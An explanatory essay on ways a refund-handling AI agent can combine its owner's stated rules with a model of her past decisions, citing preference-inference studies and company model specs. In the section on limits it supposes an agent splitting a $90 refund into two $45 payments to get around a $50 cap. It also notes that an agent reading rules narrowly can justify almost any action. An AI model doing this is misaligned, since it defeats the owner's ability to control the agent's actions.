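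The hardest pattern in those records was a burst of interest, which could be a passing need or the start of something lasting. Six refusals in a row are just as ambiguous. The owner may have a new policy or have had a bad Friday, or all six customers may have tried to return things they broke themselves. The model can detect that her decisions have changed, but the agent will usually have to ask her why.

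## Combining stated rules with a fitted model

When an agent notices that its owner has refused six regulars in a row and asks her why, it is already combining a fitted model with her authority. The model detects the change and the owner explains it. There are at least four ways to divide the work:

- Gap-filling: the agent follows the stated rule wherever it applies, and the model decides what the rule leaves open.
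- Limits: the model decides, but stated rules fix what the agent may never do.
- Flagging: the agent follows rules and orders, but asks first when the model suggests that one of them is a mistake.
- Ratified rules: the agent writes the model out as rules, which the principal edits and approves before they take effect.

### Filling the gaps in a rule

The shop owner's rule, refunds "only with a receipt, within 30 days", doesn't mention postage. A customer returns a faulty kettle on day 10 with the receipt and asks for the return postage too. According to the log, the owner has nearly always paid postage on faulty goods, so a gap-filling agent pays it. This does little to undermine her authority, because she has given no instruction about postage and probably expects the agent to settle such details.

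The agent still refuses regulars who have no receipt, so it doesn't use the most valuable information in the log, but it adapts to her announcement about regulars at once. Her harshness towards one group can affect only what the rule leaves open, though that includes postage.

It can be hard to tell whether a rule has a gap. The owner's rule covers refunds but doesn't mention store credit. An agent whose model favours regulars could offer them credit without a receipt, reasoning that credit isn't a refund. The owner might be pleased, or she might say she meant that nobody gets anything without a receipt. An agent that reads rules narrowly enough can justify acting on almost any prediction its model makes.

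In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues tested how well agents fill gaps in a person's instructions from what they have seen that person do. For example, "prepare an apple" doesn't specify whether to wash or cut the apple, or where to put it. In their benchmark, Preference-based Planning, an agent sees three demonstrations of a simulated user's behaviour and then gets an instruction like this in a new scene. The benchmark has 5,000 such tests covering 290 preferences. The main experiments used preferences about how to handle or store things, such as keeping eggs in the fridge or the pantry, and about the order of tasks.

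The score is the number of steps someone would have to add, remove or replace to turn the agent's plan into the correct one, so lower is better. Correct plans averaged about 16 steps for handling and storage, and 36 for order. GPT-5.5 received the demonstrations as accurate written logs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro received them as video.

| How the agent got the preference | GPT-5.5, handling | GPT-5.5, order | Gemini, handling | Gemini, order |
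|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned directly from the demonstrations | 6.07 | 21.92 | 8.72 | 24.51 |
| Inferred the preference, stated it, then planned | 2.41 | 12.48 | 4.28 | 12.57 |
| Received the true preference | 0.14 | 9.77 | 0.16 | 10.24 |

For handling and storage, nearly all of the error came from failing to infer the preference, since both models planned almost perfectly once they had it. This was less true for order, where GPT-5.5 was still off by almost ten steps when it had the true preference.

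Stating the preference first cut the error roughly in half compared with the agents in the first row, whose prompts didn't mention preferences. Most of that improvement came from inferring a preference at all, even without writing it down. Writing it down added a smaller gain, which was largest for order.

GPT-5.5 named the right preference 85% of the time with the demonstrations and 50% without them, so it could often infer the preference from common sense alone. Every language model tested carried out the literal instruction more than 95% of the time, so almost all the failures involved unstated preferences. But the benchmark is synthetic, and each test has one correct preference. The owner's log also contains slips and prejudices, which an agent could state accurately but have no reason to follow.

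### Letting the model decide within limits

The owner's rule can also be read as a limit, which forbids the agent to pay anyone without a receipt or after 30 days but doesn't require it to pay everyone else. This matters when a customer from the group she treats harshly brings a receipt on day 10. A gap-filling agent takes the rule to cover the case and pays. An agent that treats the rule as a limit turns to the model, which has learned her harshness, so the agent may refuse. She could add a rule that the agent must pay anyone who brings a receipt within 30 days, but then it would have little use for the model.

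A major advantage of limits is that they hold however bad the model is. If the payment system allows at most 20 refunds a day of at most $50 each, the agent can't pay out more than $1,000 a day. The owner can consent to that risk without understanding the model, because she knows the most she can lose in a day. She can also change a limit immediately, whereas decisions within the limits change only as fast as the model adapts.

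Limits fail when the owner didn't foresee a problem or couldn't write a rule to catch it. A $50 cap blocks a $60 refund that she would gladly pay, but allows 20 smaller payments to the same fraudster. An agent trained to please customers might also get around the cap by splitting a $90 refund into two of $45. Within the limits, the owner has delegated her authority, so she needs to be content for the agent to act on the model.

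### Asking when an order looks mistaken

On a Friday evening, the owner tells the agent to refuse a refund to a stranger who has a receipt on day 10. The request scores 8 on the refund formula, above the 5 needed for payment. An agent that flags conflicts replies that she usually pays such requests and asks whether she wants to refuse anyway. It then follows her answer, so it never relies on hypothetical consent.

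How much accuracy this adds depends on how often the agent's doubts are justified. Take again the owner whose orders are right 95% of the time on Tuesdays and 60% on Friday evenings, and the model that is right 85% of the time on both. An agent that questions every order its model disagrees with would get these results:

| | Tuesday | Friday evening |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that the agent questions | 18.5% | 43% |
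| Questions that concern a real mistake | 23% | 79% |
| Correct decisions if she confirms every order | 95% | 60% |
| Correct decisions if she answers every question correctly | 99% | 94% |

On Tuesdays, more than three in four questions are false alarms. If the owner gets used to pressing "yes" without reading them, she will do the same on Fridays, when the questions are most useful. She is also tired when she answers on Fridays. If the customer can wait, the agent would do better to hold the refusal until Saturday and ask her then.

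A flagging agent can ask misguided questions when its model is faulty. When the owner wants to pay a customer from the group she treats harshly, the model predicts a refusal, so the agent asks whether she is sure. If the model counts all past cases equally, then after her announcement about regulars the agent would question about 160 refusals before the model's prediction changed. If the agent obeyed without asking questions for an initial period, like the one Milli and colleagues simulated, it could find out how often its questions would have been pointless.

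A simple test for whether a question is worth asking is

p × a × L > c

where p is the probability that the order is a mistake, a is the probability that she reads the question and corrects the mistake, L is what the correction saves and c is the cost of interrupting her. If a correction saves $40 and an interruption costs $1, an agent whose owner reads everything should ask whenever p is above 2.5%. If she catches only a quarter of the mistakes put to her, p has to be above 10%.

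However, *a* falls as the agent asks more questions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, warns that asking people to confirm trivial actions could get them used to "automatically confirming all requests". In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reports that users of its programming agent approve 93% of permission prompts.

That figure doesn't prove that users approve without reading, since careful users would also approve 93% of prompts if they wanted 93% of the proposed actions. But if a careful user would have refused ten of every 100 requests, someone who approves 93 lets at least three bad ones through. The shop owner could test her attention by having the agent occasionally include a request she has already said she would refuse.

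Asking too little can also do harm. In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) had 21 language models answer problems in mathematics, science and social reasoning for simulated users who wanted the answers explained in different ways. One user might want plain language and reassurance, and another technical terms. The models could ask up to five questions before answering. The test used ten sets of problems and 10,000 combinations of user and problem.

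In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and problem set (29%), the answers a model gave after asking users questions suited them less well than the same model's unpersonalised answers. The models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to do better. Li and colleagues suggest that models overcorrect, changing parts of an answer that were already fine. In the shop, an agent might ask one question, learn that the owner is fond of her regulars, and start accepting their broken kettles on day 90.

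But more questions don't always help. When the researchers made models ask a fixed number, further questions improved the fit in social reasoning but worsened it in mathematics and science. Personalising also reduced accuracy, from 65.2% to 60.1% when models asked for the user's preferences and to 61.8% when they received the preferences without asking. An agent can therefore handle a preference badly even after learning it. The users were simulated, gave minimal answers and cared about the style of an explanation, so these figures can't be carried over directly to decisions about money.

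### Writing the model out for approval

The refund formula is hard to approve as it stands, because few shopkeepers have a view on whether 0.067 is the right number of points to take off per day. But with payment set at a score of 5 or more, it is equivalent to four plain rules:

- Strangers without a receipt get no refund.
- Regulars without a receipt get a refund up to day 25.
- Strangers with a receipt get a refund up to day 55.
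- Regulars with a receipt get a refund up to day 85.

The owner would probably object to the last two, since her own rule says 30 days. She would have particular reason to distrust day 85, because the formula was fitted to requests no older than 40 days. She could change both limits to 30 and keep the line about regulars without receipts until she ends the exception.

Once she approves a line, it becomes a stated rule with her authority, and the agent no longer has to rely on a prediction. She has also read the policy and consented to it. Unlike her original rule, the approved list can include her exception for regulars.

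Writing the model out can also expose a bias. If the regression has a column for postcodes, a faithful translation will include a line about them, which she can strike out. A language model that summarises the log in its own words might instead write "take extra care with customers who seem unreliable". She could approve that sentence without noticing that it preserves her harshness towards one group. It would help to show her, next to each line, some past requests that the line would decide differently.

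A short list of rules won't cover everything the owner knows. To allow the refund she gave on day 60 to the man whose wife had just died, the list would need a rule about hardship, and she may not think of one. Approved rules also go out of date, so the agent should keep comparing them with her later decisions and propose changes.

Ellis and Huang found that prompts Claude wrote from people's choices predicted about as well as the choices themselves, so turning choices into words need not lose much information. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) introduces CLIPR, a system that gets its rules mainly from conversation. CLIPR looks at some typical requests, without the right answers, and asks the user about differences that could matter, such as whether they like their drinks hot or cold. It then writes a short list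 of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold", and applies them to new requests.

CLIPR also monitors how often its decisions are right. If accuracy drops well below its usual level, the system can ask another question and propose a revised list of rules. It adopts the revision only if the new rules would have done at least as well as the current ones on the decisions it has made since its last revision.

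The main tests used three sets of household tasks, four language models, and users simulated by another language model. The most informative comparison is with the interview method of Li, Tamkin and colleagues, which works from the conversation without turning it into rules. CLIPR chose the preferred action 83% of the time in kitchen tasks, against 64% for the interview method, 48% against 34% in tidying, and 67% against 60% in fetching objects. Language models could usually use rules that a different model had learned, so an owner might be able to keep her rules when she changes agents.

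In a study with 30 people, CLIPR scored 84% on kitchen requests similar to those it had asked about, and the interview method scored 70%. On less familiar requests, the scores were close, at 87% and 85%. Twenty-nine of the 30 participants agreed that the rules accurately represented their preferences. That is encouraging, but nearly all of Fell's participants also approved of their agents, and some of those agents often got new questions wrong.

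Checking revisions against past decisions protects the rules from bad answers. When Hyk and Saisubramanian had a simulated user contradict its own preferences, CLIPR adopted only eight of 33 proposed revisions. But the same check would delay a new rule when a principal changes her mind. Suppose the agent has correctly paid 20 regulars since its last revision, and the owner then ends the exception. The new rule contradicts all 20 decisions, so it fails the check until she has corrected the agent in 20 more cases.

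Hyk and Saisubramanian say that CLIPR assumes stable preferences and is meant to fix errors in the first interview. They also assume that the user says whether each decision was right, which a shop owner who delegated refunds to save time may not want to do. If her agent worked this way, it would need to let her announcements bypass the check, because they change which decisions are correct.

### The same refund requests under each arrangement

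The table assumes that the owner's original rule applies except where she has approved a new list, and that the model has learned both her exception for regulars and her bias.

| Request | Gap-filling | Limits | Flagging | Ratified rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty kettle with a receipt, day 10, customer also wants postage | pays both | pays both | pays for the kettle, asks about postage | pays for the kettle, and postage if she approved a line about it |
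| Regular without a receipt, day 10, before the announcement | refuses | refuses | asks | pays |
| Customer from the group she treats harshly, with a receipt, day 10 | pays | may refuse | asks | pays, if she struck out the bias |
| Stranger with a receipt, day 10, whom she orders the agent to refuse on Friday evening | refuses | refuses | asks | refuses |
| Regular without a receipt, day 10, after the announcement | refuses | refuses | asks until the model catches up | refuses |

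Only the ratified list lets the agent refund the regular before the announcement without interrupting the owner. It can't help the stranger on Friday evening, because a direct order overrides a standing rule unless the owner has also approved a line about Friday orders. The flagging agent asks about all five requests, which would be intolerable if they were typical, but most requests in a shop are more like the broken kettle on day three.

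### What AI companies tell their models

An agent can use several of these arrangements at once, and OpenAI's instructions to its models combine them. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added principles for agents to its Model Spec in September 2025, comparing the agent to a consultant working for a client under an agreed scope of work. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's announcements, records a larger revision on 29 October 2026. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, and added guidance on memory and personalisation. It also revised the guidance on side effects, so the current wording may differ from the October 2025 provisions described here.

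OpenAI allows its models to fill gaps in instructions with inferred wishes. The models should interpret instructions in light of context, including the user's history where they have it. That history can override the lowest level of OpenAI's defaults, called guidelines, which cover matters such as swearing, but not an explicit instruction from the user, which ranks higher. The models also must not pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically imply. For example, if a user is having trouble with a colleague, the assistant can suggest what to say but must never message the colleague on its own initiative.

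Anthropic's constitution for Claude leaves more to judgment. Claude should consider a person's underlying goals and unstated standards without assuming too much. Either approach would probably let the shop's agent pay the postage on the faulty kettle. OpenAI's approach is easier to check, because the agent should agree in advance on what it may do, what it may spend and when it must stop for approval. In one of OpenAI's examples, an assistant asked to book a trip to London proposes a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, then waits for the user to agree.

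When an instruction conflicts with what the user seems to want, OpenAI and Anthropic both want the model to point out the conflict. OpenAI gives the example of a user who may have left out the word "not", and tells its models to err on the side of asking before they do anything with serious consequences. The models may push back politely but should respect the user's final decision. Anthropic similarly wants Claude to say when a course of action seems mistaken, and then to respect the principal's decision.

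OpenAI is especially strict once a user has agreed to a scope. The agent must stay within it, even when going beyond it looks better for the user, and must ask if it needs more freedom. So the agent can't pay for the blender based on a prediction of regret, however accurate.

OpenAI gives a related reason for not letting models choose which instructions to obey. If the company trained them to choose by its own view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions on a very broad scale. Inferring wishes raises a similar worry, because when a user's wishes are unclear, a model may fall back on whatever its training favoured.

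Microsoft's September draft code of conduct for its own models puts even more weight on human control, ranking it above capability, autonomy and finishing the task (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. An agent that followed the draft would leave a $90 refund unpaid rather than split it to get under a $50 cap.

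OpenAI asks its models to prefer reversible actions, and to make backups or do a trial run before taking actions that can't be undone. If a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead, and it should show the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any. Anthropic tells Claude to look for ways to keep working during long tasks, because stopping for human input can cause long delays, but says a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. Microsoft's draft requires agents to accept shutdown, which lets a person stop an agent partway through a task but can't recover money the agent has already paid out.

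These documents describe what the companies intend, and their models may behave differently. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version of its Model Spec that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.
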